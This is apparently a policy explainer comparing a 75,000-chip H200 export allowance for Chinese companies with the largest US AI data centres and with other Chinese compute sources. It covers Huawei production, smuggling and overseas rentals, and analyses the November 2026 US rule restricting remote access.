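At 57 tokens per second, about 160 of these racks would match all 75,000 H200s. By SemiAnalysis' figures, the H200s would draw about 103 megawatts, which is very close to Bloomberg's estimate for a data centre of that size. The racks would need about 24 megawatts. These comparisons are approximate, because SemiAnalysis warns that its figures for systems with separate reading and writing chips may count only one of the two groups of chips.

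Nvidia advertises much larger advantages for its GB300 systems. It cited SemiAnalysis data showing up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of its Hopper systems, according to Bacudo (2026), in *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs*. It also reported a twentyfold lead over the H200 on an agent benchmark with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer model with 1.6 trillion weights, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. Nvidia has a strong incentive to choose flattering tests, and the typical gain could be well below "up to 50 times".

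Still, the gap is probably wider for newer models than for DeepSeek R1. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips can't do directly. When SemiAnalysis tested both chips on Z.ai's GLM-5, the B200 gave up to 3.65 times the H200's performance per dollar, and most of the gain came from the 4-bit format. The rack also has an advantage with larger models because its chips can share about 20 TB of memory.

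The next generation will put the H200 further behind. In Nvidia's own results for DeepSeek R1, each chip in a Vera Rubin rack processes about 16,400 tokens per second, 75% more than a GB300.

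## How does a 75,000-chip cluster compare with the largest in the United States?

A cluster of 75,000 H200s would have about a twentieth of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre in the United States. Four other American sites each have more than ten times the computing power of such a cluster. But it would have been among the largest in the world in August 2024, and it would still be about as big as one of China's largest AI data centres.

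### How much power would the chips need?

Companies usually describe the size of a data centre in megawatts. Hawkins and King estimated that a cluster of 75,000 H200s would draw roughly 100 megawatts. The chips themselves would draw 52.5 megawatts of that. The servers' general-purpose processors, memory and fans also use power, as does the network equipment that connects the servers.

One xAI site with 11,000 H100s and 1,448 older A100s needs 17.3 megawatts, according to Epoch AI data that Globaia republished. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The H200 draws as much power as the H100, so at that rate 75,000 H200s would need about 104 megawatts.

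This figure is the IT power, which excludes cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates a whole facility's peak power by multiplying its IT power by about 1.2 for the biggest operators, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others. With these multipliers, the capped chips would need 125–146 megawatts in total, so Bloomberg's 100 megawatts is closer to their IT power.

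The difference between total capacity and IT power matters when comparing sites, because companies often announce total capacity, which is larger. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, of which 824 megawatts is IT power.

Each of Abilene's eight buildings has 103 megawatts of IT power, almost exactly what 75,000 H200s need. But each building has as much compute as about 127,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). That is 1.7 times what the H200s would provide with the same power, because Abilene uses Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

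### The largest American sites

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for late 2026, along with the largest single Google site in Epoch's June data. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI business, formerly xAI. The last two columns divide each site's running compute by the compute of 75,000 H200s and of 150,000 H200s.

| Site | Chip owner (main users) | IT power running | H100-equivalents running | Planned size | Date of estimate | Multiple of 75,000 | Multiple of 150,000 |
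|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (also Anthropic, Cursor) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,531 MW; 1,824,000 in 2027 | Nov 2026 | 19.7 | 9.8 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle (OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | complete | Nov 2026 | 13.6 | 6.8 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon (Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,925 MW; 1,746,000 in 2028 | Oct 2026 | 10.9 | 5.5 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,022 MW; 1,164,000 in 2028 | Nov 2026 | 10.3 | 5.1 |
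| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft (probably also OpenAI) | 636 MW | 769,000 | complete | July 2026 | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft (probably also OpenAI) | 369 MW | 446,000 | 2,263 MW; 4,528,000 in 2028 | July 2026 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Pryor North, Oklahoma | Google | – | about 310,000 | – | June 2026 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

ByteDance and Tencent would compare slightly better than the last column shows, because half of their licensed chips are from AMD, which are faster. Colossus 2 has 8.5 times the compute that each company's two licences allow.

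The 950,000 H200s that Alibaba requested would have been enough for the third-largest site in the table by compute. They would have needed about 1.3 gigawatts of IT power, more than Colossus 2 uses now. The 10,000 chips that several Chinese companies reportedly received have less than 1% of Colossus 2's compute.

The multiples compare peak speed and probably understate the American lead in inference. Epoch AI counts a Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, but Blackwell outperformed the H200 roughly six- or sevenfold in SemiAnalysis' tests.

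#### How much of this is certainly running?

Company statements support only part of these totals. SpaceX's stock-market filing describes two clusters of 110,000 Blackwell chips each at Colossus 2 and an expansion of at least 220,000 more, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Together these come to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, 15 times the cap. Epoch AI listed the site at 946 megawatts on 6 November and raised its figure to 1,246 by the end of the month.

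The local power supply fits the lower figure better. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the generating capacity for Colossus 2 at about 1,300 megawatts, with more under construction. That would be enough for 946 megawatts of IT power plus cooling, but probably not for 1,246 megawatts plus cooling unless more turbines have started running since.

An Oracle executive said on 10 September that six of the eight buildings at Abilene had been "delivered to the customer". Those six have about ten times the compute of 75,000 H200s. Epoch AI used the pace of construction to estimate when the other two would open.

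Amazon last gave a firm number for New Carlisle in October 2025, when it said that nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips were running there. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) converts that to 300,000 H100-equivalents, four times the cap. Epoch AI inferred from satellite images and typical construction times that another eleven buildings have opened since. Amazon expects the full site to have 30 buildings and draw up to 2.2 gigawatts, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025).

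Part of Meta's Prometheus site consists of large weatherproof tents, and an infrared drone video from 31 August showed heat coming from the roof vents of four of the six tents beside one power plant. That evidence supports an estimate of 536,000 H100-equivalents, seven times the cap, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026). The table's figure of 770,000 assumes that two gas power plants were fully working by the end of November, as planning documents had suggested.

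Google's position in the table depends on what counts as one site. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart count as one site. Google has a cluster of four campuses across three counties in central Ohio, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. Epoch AI's June data list the New Albany, Columbus and Lancaster sites separately, but together they have about 520,000 H100-equivalents, more than Pryor North.

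### How do outsiders measure a data centre?

Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news, social media and other databases. It then studies satellite images, building and air-quality permits, and company disclosures to work out how much computing equipment a site can hold.

Cooling equipment is often the best clue. Almost all the electricity that a server uses turns into heat, and the cooling units that remove it usually stand on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can see them. Analysts use the type, size and number of units to estimate how much heat the building can remove, and from that its IT power. They then estimate the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power that each chip and its share of the server need. When a company has disclosed its chip count, Epoch AI instead calculates the power from that count, which it considers more reliable.

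The analysts also have to judge whether a finished building is running. They look for signs of cooling, such as water vapour above a cooling tower or spinning fans, which can leave coloured "ghosts" in an image because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. Cranes and construction vehicles suggest that the building isn't running yet.

Epoch AI says its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, the true value would probably be between 890 and 1,740 megawatts. The error in compute can be larger because the analysts may also be wrong about the chips. The accuracy figure is Epoch AI's own, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that nobody had published a baseline assessment of the benefits and limitations of the satellite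 imagery method.

Some corrections have been large:

- In April 2026, an Oracle post implied that only 200 megawatts were running at Abilene. Epoch AI had thought the site reached 600 megawatts of total facility power at the start of the month, and moved that date to late May, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026).
- In June, Epoch AI listed Prometheus as the world's largest site, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May. Its later estimate for the same month is 419,000.
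- On 6 November, it cut its estimate for Huawei's data centre in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026).

Errors of this size don't change the basic comparison. Even if Colossus 2 had half its estimated compute, it would still have almost ten times as much as 75,000 H200s. But the errors make the order of the American sites uncertain, since Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta are practically tied and New Carlisle is only slightly ahead. A larger site could also be missing, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its database covered 44% of the world's AI compute in September.

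### When did an American company first have this much compute?

American companies had passed the equivalent of 75,000 H200s at a single site by August or September 2024. Google's data centre in Papillion, Nebraska, had about 80,000 H100-equivalents by 11 August, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's list of record holders begins that month, so Google may have reached that size earlier. Musk's Colossus 1 reached 100,000 on 2 September and 200,000 in February 2025.

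A Chinese company that switched on 75,000 H200s in December 2026 would be about 27 months behind Colossus 1. With 150,000, it would be 22 to 27 months behind.

Since August 2024, the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten months because newer chips do more work per watt. Colossus 2 has twelve times the IT power that 75,000 H200s would need but almost twenty times their compute.

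Because of this growth, a fixed cap falls further behind the largest US site over time. When Bloomberg reported the discussions in March 2026, the largest site was New Carlisle, with about 471,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's current estimates, or six times the cap. By the end of November, the largest site had twenty times the cap. Even if the limit turned out to be 75,000 chips a year, it would not keep pace, because the computing power of the largest site doubles every seven months and so more than triples in a year.

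The planned sites are much larger still. In 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin would have 60 times the compute of 75,000 H200s, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026). Meta's Hyperion, which has no chips running yet, would have 70 times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*. Epoch AI's estimates of Hyperion's planned IT power range from 1,632 to 2,064 megawatts, so these projections are much less certain than the figures for working sites.

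### How does it compare with a large Chinese site?

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, only slightly more than 75,000 H200s. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) describe it as one of China's largest AI data centres. After a broad search of the main Chinese hubs, they found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. One of them was Wuhu, but Epoch AI's latest estimate is that Wuhu is smaller than Horinger.

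The company has not published its chip count, so the Horinger estimate starts from the cooling equipment on four buildings, which could support 286 megawatts of IT power. Racks in the area are reportedly about 76% full, which lowers the figure to about 216 megawatts. Excluding one building that has not opened yet leaves about 170 megawatts.

Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's estimated chip sales to work out which chips the company would have had when each building opened, and estimated that the site has 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C performs at about 0.76 H100-equivalents. Their 90% confidence interval for the site's total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so it could have anywhere from about half to almost twice the compute of 75,000 H200s.

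A cluster of 75,000 H200s would be 5.1% as large as Colossus 2, using Epoch AI's newer estimate for that site. Horinger is 5.5% as large by the same estimate, and about 7% as large by the earlier figure of 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

The H200s would need about a third less electricity than Horinger for the same computing power, at 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent compared with about 2.1. Colossus 2 uses 0.8. China has plenty of power, so Horinger's higher power use matters less than it would in the United States, but the site also needs more chips, servers and cooling to do the same work.

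Huawei is expanding Horinger slowly by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than twice the capped amount. If a Chinese company used its full 75,000-chip allowance and put all the chips in one place, the site would be in the same class as Huawei's flagship.

### Comparing whole companies

A comparison with single sites overstates the capped company's relative size, because the big American developers use many data centres. The table gives low and high totals for the sites that Epoch AI links to four of these developers. Only the high totals include shared sites, sites where Epoch AI is guessing who the user is, and expansions at Google and Meta that it had only forecast in June.

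| Company | Main sites counted | H100-equivalents | Multiple of 75,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Colossus 1, Lake Mariner; high figure adds Colossus 2 and two Amazon sites in Mississippi | 1.4–3.2 million | 18–43 |
| OpenAI | Abilene, Microsoft's Project Osmium; high figure adds both Fairwater sites and Goodyear | 1.2–2.6 million | 16–35 |
| Google | 14 to 17 sites, the largest at Pryor | 1.7–2.4 million | 23–32 |
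| Meta | Prometheus and five or six others | 1.6–1.8 million | 21–24 |

The high figures for Anthropic and OpenAI overstate their compute because they count each shared site in full. Anthropic, for example, shares Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor. But it has had Colossus 1 to itself since May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026).

But the totals also leave out every data centre that Epoch AI hasn't found or matched to a user. OpenAI already had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, so even its high figure may be too low. For all four companies, a multiple of 20 to 40 is a reasonable guess.

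The world had about 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of an Epoch AI article. One company's 75,000 H200s would be 0.4% of that. If ByteDance and Tencent held the only AMD licences, all the chips that BIS had licensed for China by May would total roughly 930,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than OpenAI has at Abilene.

These multiples measure how small the American allowance is, not how far behind a Chinese company would be overall, because the company would also have other chips.

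### What does one very large site still add?

Most of a lab's work depends little on having all the chips in one place. Researchers can run separate experiments at separate sites, and a company can serve users from many data centres. Reinforcement learning is also fairly easy to split between sites, because the chips that generate a model's attempts at a task need updated weights only occasionally.

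Training on text is harder to spread across data centres, but companies already do it. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres. According to *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated network to train models across both. The company says this will shorten some jobs from several months to weeks.

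The usual way to train a model across several sites is to keep a complete copy of it at each site and train each copy on different text. After every training step, the sites exchange their corrections to the weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per correction, each site has to send about 2 terabytes. This takes 1.6 seconds over a 10-terabit-per-second connection, and the sites can send some of the corrections while they are still calculating the rest.

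Chips that share the work on one copy of the model have to exchange results many times in every training step. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel the 1,000 kilometres between the two Fairwater sites, which is too long to wait for each exchange, so these chips have to be close together.

A single large site avoids the cost of the long-distance connection and the delays when it fails. It also gives engineers more freedom in how they divide up a model. These advantages matter for the largest training runs, but less than having more chips.

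A lab may not use a whole site for one training run. According to SpaceX's filing, the first two clusters at Colossus 2 have 110,000 Blackwell chips each, or about 278,000 H100-equivalents per cluster. A run confined to one of them would have 3.7 times the compute of 75,000 H200s, compared with 20 times for the whole site.

A company with 75,000 H200s would have little need to train across several sites, since all the chips would fit in a data centre with the power capacity of one Abilene building. But at 40% utilisation, they would take almost 13 months to repeat the training of GPT-6 Astra, while the whole Abilene site could do it in about a month.

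## What other compute do Chinese companies have?

Chinese companies probably had access to 2–2.5 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, including chips that they rented abroad. One company's 75,000 H200s would add only 3–4% to that total, but they would add perhaps a sixth to a third to the compute that ByteDance or Alibaba had before November 2026. That fraction could double, because a US rule that took effect on 19 November may end most of the two companies' large rentals abroad.

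By a rough calculation, Chinese firms had 2–2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of March. This assumes that 60–75% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents were in the United States, which has about six times as much compute installed as Chinese firms can use anywhere, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026). The Chinese total has surely grown since March.

The table gives a separate estimate for each source, excluding the H200s delivered under licence. The estimates add up to between 0.9 and 4.4 million, a range that is consistent with the national figure but too wide to confirm it.

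| Source | H100-equivalents | Multiple of 75,000 H200s | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800s and H800s, bought up to late 2023 | 100,000–250,000 | 1.3–3.3 | Nvidia's revenue |
| H20s, bought from 2024 to April 2025 | about 200,000 | 2.7 | a sales forecast and Nvidia's revenue |
| Chinese-made chips, to the end of 2026 | 300,000–1,000,000 | 4–13 | production forecasts |
| Chips rented abroad, before the November rule | 200,000–1,000,000 | 2.7–13 | contracts and budgets |
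| Smuggled chips | 140,000–1,900,000 | 1.9–25 | one estimate for 2024 and one of total power |

### Nvidia chips from before the H200

After the first US export controls in October 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections between chips. The US banned sales of both to China a year later.

Nvidia said in November 2023 that 20–25% of its data-centre revenue had recently come from China and a few other restricted destinations. Its data-centre revenue was about $29 billion in the three quarters to October, so $6–7 billion came from these destinations. At $30,000–40,000 each, that would have bought 150,000–240,000 H100-equivalents. The table's range starts lower because some of the money went on network equipment or came from countries other than China.

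The H20 came next. According to the Financial Times, SemiAnalysis forecast in mid-2024 that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s to China that year. Nvidia then sold another $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, or about 220,000–370,000 chips, depending on the price. At 0.15 H100-equivalents per chip, the whole stock comes to about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

This understates how useful the H20s are for inference, because each has 83% of the H200's memory bandwidth. Together, 1.3 million H20s have more memory bandwidth than a million H200s. A company that already has a lot of H20s would therefore gain much more from 75,000 H200s in training than in inference.

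### How many chips can Huawei make?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, averaged several forecasts of Huawei's output in 2026 and got about 390,000 H200-equivalents, or about five times the cap for one company. Huawei would have to make about 510,000 Ascend 910C chips to reach that total, since each is worth 0.76 H100-equivalents.

Forecasts of Huawei's AI chip production vary a lot. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, or about 150,000 H100-equivalents if all were 910Cs. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for its whole Ascend range. A die is a single piece of processed silicon, and a 910C contains two, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for 800,000 910Cs, or about 610,000 H100-equivalents.

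Analysts also disagree about yield, the share of dies that work. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it has to print the finest patterns in several passes, and each pass can introduce defects. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that only about 20% of the dies SMIC made for the best chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, were usable. An analyst who assumed a 40% yield would estimate twice as many chips from the same factory as one who assumed 20%.

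High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be a tighter limit. It consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. A 910C needs eight stacks, so a million stacks supply only 125,000 chips. The United States banned HBM exports to China in December 2024. Forecasts since then depend on how much foreign HBM Huawei had stored and how quickly Chinese firms learn to make their own. Huawei announced in 2025 that its Ascend 950 series would use its own memory design. If Huawei can make enough of that memory, the older forecasts are probably too low.

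Chinese companies have also used foreign foundries, which make chips for other companies. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC made more than two million Ascend dies for companies acting on Huawei's behalf before it stopped the shipments in 2024, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. That is enough for up to a million 910Cs. A forecast that includes chips assembled from these dies will be well above one that counts only what SMIC can make, but the supply of these dies will run out.

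The November rule makes it harder for other Chinese designers to use foreign foundries. BIS presumes that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The rule gives the manufacturer fewer ways to show that a chip is not restricted when the designer lacks US approval, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

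#### Are these chips good enough?

Chinese companies can increasingly use Huawei's chips for inference. In 2025, DeepSeek still generated most of its tokens on Western hardware, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported. "Flash" usually means a small, cheap model, so this doesn't show that the chips could serve DeepSeek's largest models as easily.

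Tencent's experience is similar. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, told analysts in November that the company could run its inference on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Tencent's office agent, WorkBuddy, alone uses more than 100 trillion tokens a day. That is at least three times as many as 75,000 H200s could process in a day running DeepSeek R1, so Tencent must be relying on much smaller models, a lot of caching or more chips than "limited" suggests. WorkBuddy also runs other companies' models, some of which may run on other companies' chips.

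Chinese chips are harder to use for training models than for running them. SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model in 2025. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November 2026 that chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, could already support the training of "ultra-large-scale" models. But he expects production to ramp up only in 2027 or 2028, and Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which gives him a reason to sound optimistic.

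### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median would be almost twice the cap for one company.

A newer estimate is much higher. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short news summary, reports that SemiAnalysis' data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. How much compute that represents depends on the chip generation. At the 1.4 kilowatts that a Hopper chip and its share of the server need, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. At the efficiency of the Blackwell chips in Abilene, it would power 1.9 million. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling, the total could be as low as 0.8 million.

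Even 0.8 million would be at least a third of all the compute available to Chinese firms in March, which seems high for smuggling. SemiAnalysis's figure could also include chips that Nvidia sold legally before the US restricted them. China's H20s and their servers alone would need more than a gigawatt, which would explain most of the figure. But if SemiAnalysis counted only smuggled chips, smuggling has brought in at least ten times as much compute as the cap allows one company.

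The best-known suspected smuggler is Megaspeed, the Singapore company under US investigation. It also rents computing power in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese companies (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed, reportedly helped to broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and some of those chips may have gone to China (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). $12 billion would buy about 440,000 H200s at $27,000 each.

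The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on its Entity List in late November, so suppliers need a licence to sell them American technology. Adding up the rows of the table risks counting some chips twice, because a chip that Megaspeed bought for Malaysia could appear in one analyst's total as rented and in another's as smuggled.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent the Nvidia chips that it wasn't allowed to buy. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export controls did not apply to selling computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Renting was not an export because the chips stayed where they were. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that Chinese companies could even rent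 chips in data centres inside the United States, and found that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted technology through foreign cloud services.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called renting "a path of least resistance" around the limits on physical exports. Renting also gave Chinese companies access to newer chips than the H200. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent secured a deal worth about $1.2 billion, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl. INF Tech's chips come to nearly 6,000 H100-equivalents, only 8% of the cap. At $3 per H100-hour, Tencent's deal would pay for about 15,000 H100s for three years.

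ByteDance's plans were much larger. In January 2025, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend about $12 billion on AI infrastructure that year, including $6.8 billion abroad, mostly to train models on advanced Nvidia chips. The $6.8 billion would buy up to 250,000 H200s at Nvidia's later price for China, though it also had to cover other equipment. In November 2025, the newspaper reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were both training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres.

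Tencent's accounts suggest that rentals grew quickly in 2026. According to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a Chinese blogger's notes on the results, Tencent's free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter. Without prepayments, most of them for compute, it would have been plus 16.9 billion. Tencent therefore prepaid about 86 billion yuan, or $13 billion, in three months. At $3 per H100-hour, that would rent about 160,000 H100-equivalents for three years, more than twice the cap. The capacity abroad was smaller, because some of the money probably went to suppliers in China and rents have risen since.

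The estimates for Tencent's prepayments, ByteDance's budget and Megaspeed's purchases add up to about 850,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these estimates overlap and others are based only on plans, so the total could be far lower. But they leave out Alibaba and the smaller AI companies, so the table's range goes up to a million.

Companies had reason to expect the restrictions. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Just before the new rule, one big Chinese cloud company was discussing whether to lock in foreign capacity, and others were asking data-centre operators to reserve it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

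### The rule of November 2026

The rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed BIS to issue it, which is unusual. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad to get around chip export limits.

According to the lawyers' accounts, the rule controls what people may do with the chips. Anyone who exports or re-exports an advanced chip, or transfers it to someone else within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use it to provide "significant" compute to a company with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so the rule covers a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. AIAIAI.FYI describes the rule less precisely, as treating remote access as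 an export.

The rule also applies when the use of a chip changes. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local customers and later wants to rent them to ByteDance, it needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. Suppliers can't avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign server.

#### What counts as significant compute?

The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. An H200 has about 15,800, so a data centre could provide about 760 of them without a licence, or 1% of the 75,000-chip cap. The limit for B200s is about 330.

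Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a large cluster among several buildings. The wording suggests that all of a data centre's Chinese customers count towards the same limit, though Morrison Foerster advises companies to send BIS comments on this, among other points.

A cluster of 760 H200s is nearly useless for training a leading model, because it would need more than four months just to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024. A company that wanted to rent as much compute as 75,000 H200s would need about 99 separate data centres of this size, and it couldn't link them for one training run.

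The limit is much less severe for inference, because users don't all have to be on the same cluster. A site with 760 H200s running DeepSeek R1 could process 65–320 billion tokens a day, enough for at least 2.6 million people who chat a few times a day. A company could rent many such sites in different countries and send each user to the nearest one.

#### What happens to existing contracts?

A data centre that was already providing significant compute to Chinese customers has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Otherwise it must cut those customers off or "face future export restrictions". Chips already in transit on 19 November can arrive until 21 December if they meet certain conditions.

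The threat of future restrictions is probably the strongest part of the rule, because data centre operators will want to buy new chips from Nvidia at some point. The operator of a finished data centre may never need to export or transfer its existing chips again, so the purpose of the licence is less clear. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable", so some operators may challenge the rule in court.

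#### The five extra countries and the exemptions

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. This applies whoever the final users are. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). American cloud companies can therefore keep building in Malaysia, but they still need a licence to rent significant compute to Chinese customers.

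Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt too. This matters a lot to ByteDance, because choosing which videos to show people is one of its main uses of AI. ByteDance could probably keep much of its foreign capacity for TikTok, and outsiders would struggle to check that none of those chips were also training a language model.

### What do companies and analysts expect?

Tencent and Alibaba both expect the rule to hurt training more than their cloud businesses. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would take longer and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Tencent had been releasing a major version roughly every two months, and 卫夕指北 writes that the market had expected the next one around the end of the year. Tencent is also withdrawing from some compute contracts it had prepaid.

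Yet Tencent isn't short of every kind of chip. In the same quarter, it rented out more of its GPUs to other companies, and its revenue from those rentals grew by over 30% from the previous quarter. A company in desperate need of compute would keep those chips for itself, unless they were unsuitable for training its models.

Wu said the rule would affect Alibaba's products next year and that cloud growth could slow to 30–45%, before recovering to at least 50% by 2028. He thought it was too early to know how the rule would affect the Qwen models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is more pessimistic. It reports that Chinese developers are simultaneously losing several methods they have relied on, since American AI companies are also clamping down on distillation.

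In response, Nvidia has already told its partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, banks have put related loans on hold, and customers have delayed or cancelled $12.6 billion of AI cloud business, according to SemiAnalysis' figures in AIAIAI.FYI. It is unclear how much of that business was for Chinese customers.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to train at home and run inference abroad, which fits the threshold well. Many had been doing the reverse, and the shift would make H200s inside China more valuable. The cap mattered little to a company that could rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia. If that company now has to train in China, 75,000 H200s could be most of the good training chips it can legally get.

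In Rhodium Group's model, if Washington controlled remote access and smuggling effectively and also withdrew the H200 licences, the US would have 12 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027, rather than 6 times. By 2030, the US could have anywhere from 5 to 17 times as much, depending mainly on how quickly China's chip production grows.

The rule could be less strict in practice, because BIS can grant licences. In Rhodium's other scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent from the big American cloud providers, and the lead peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to 3–5 times by 2030. Rhodium thinks an outcome between its two scenarios is most likely.

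### A million graphics cards?

In September 2026, Beijing signalled that it would let companies buy another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500, and ByteDance was reportedly considering buying about a million.

Nvidia's RTX Pro cards are graphics cards for workstations and ordinary servers. They use GDDR memory, which is cheaper but slower than the H200's HBM. Even the RTX Pro 6000, a higher model in the range, reads its memory at about 1.8 terabytes per second, compared with 4.8 for the H200. The cards also lack NVLink, the fast connection that lets the H200s in a server work almost as one chip. This makes them a poor choice for training large models, which requires constant communication between chips, but they can run small models well.

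US rules generally require a licence for chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. If Nvidia designed the RTX Pro 5500 to stay below that, the card has at most 30% of the H200's peak speed. A million of them would come to at most 300,000 H100-equivalents, or four times the cap, and the cap wouldn't apply to them. Beijing's choice makes sense if it wants companies to have more compute to serve their users without becoming dependent on Nvidia for training. But the cards would compete with Huawei's chips in inference, the market Beijing has been trying to reserve for Chinese products.

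### How much would 75,000 H200s add for ByteDance and Alibaba?

Neither company publishes how much compute it has, so the best guide is spending. ByteDance spent roughly 85 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2025, and Nvidia planned to charge about 190,000 yuan per H200. If ByteDance paid between one and two times that price per H100-equivalent, it would have bought 230,000–450,000 H100-equivalents. The price range allows for H20s and other chips that provide less compute per yuan.

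Alibaba's capital spending was 50.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, up 60% from a year earlier, so it probably spent about 160 billion over the year. If half of that went on AI chips, it would buy 210,000–430,000 at the same prices. Both estimates cover only one year's purchases. Including older and rented chips would raise the totals and lower the shares in the table.

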